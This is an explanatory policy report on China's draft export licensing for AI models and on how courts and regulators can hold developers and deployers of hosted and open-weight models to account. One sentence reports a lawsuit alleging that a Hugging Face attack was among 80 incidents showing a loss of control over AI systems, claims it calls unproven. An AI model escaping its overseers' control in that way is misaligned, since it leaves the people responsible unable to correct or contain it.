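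The draft makes it easier to publish a model openly than to sell it privately abroad. A developer could release its weights to the whole world with an automatic licence, but might need ordinary approval to install the same model for one foreign bank if the weights were unpublished. MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source development, though the automatic licence would still require the developer to notify the government. API access would be easier than either, which gives Chinese companies a small additional reason to keep their strongest models hosted.

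The limits could be stricter for models trained on certain data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting large models as services if they were trained on what China calls "core data". Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, with exceptions. One exception applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several other conditions, including that the model must not reproduce the important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) points out that these controls could apply even if the data never left China, because the company would be exporting a model trained on it.

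The licensing rules were probably still a draft in early December. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls them a proposal, though the law firm may have written it before then. The automatic licences are also only proposed, so companies can't yet rely on them.

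One part of the rules, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirements are less clear for a developer publishing new weights, who has no buyer and may sign no contract. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk also points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

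### Who can be ordered to act

A court or regulator can easily find a hosted provider, and the provider can usually carry out an order quickly. If the financial assistant's faults came from its model, an order to the developer could protect the clients of every wrapper company that used the same model. The developer could also preserve its records or restore an earlier version of the model. California, for example, could identify OpenAI as the defendant when it sued in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The claims are unproven.

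When a single provider controls a system, an order can also affect customers who did nothing wrong, as the June suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models did.

Developers of open-weight models are identifiable too, and courts can fine Meta or order it to stop distributing a model. To deal with copies already downloaded, the regulator would have to contact whoever runs them. It could do this for the financial assistant, because the wrapper company is a known business with customers, but it would have no realistic way to reach a criminal running the model in private.

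Open weights make it easier to settle factual disputes about how a model behaves. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives equally good investment advice to older and younger clients. A consumer group can download the model, test the claim and publish its method. The developer and the regulator can then repeat the test on identical weights, and nobody can quietly replace the model between tests. With a hosted model, all of this depends on the provider's cooperation.

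This form of accountability also has limits. The weights alone don't show whether the developer ignored warnings from its staff, where it got its data or which filters a particular host added. Showing that the advice was biased neither repays a client who lost money nor stops anyone from using the model. An embedded evaluator with full access could answer some of these questions about the developer of a closed system, but the public would have to trust the evaluator.

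Some signatories of the July 2026 open letter against restricting open-weight models, including Nvidia and Meta, had commercial reasons to sign. Those interests don't weaken the argument about verification, but that argument more clearly supports letting people examine weights than exempting the companies that deploy them from legal duties.

A sensible rule would place each duty on the party able to carry it out. The wrapper company should keep the assistant's logs and limit its transactions whichever kind of model it uses. The developer of a hosted model should also have to preserve the version involved until the investigation ends, since the wrapper company can store that version itself only if the weights are public.
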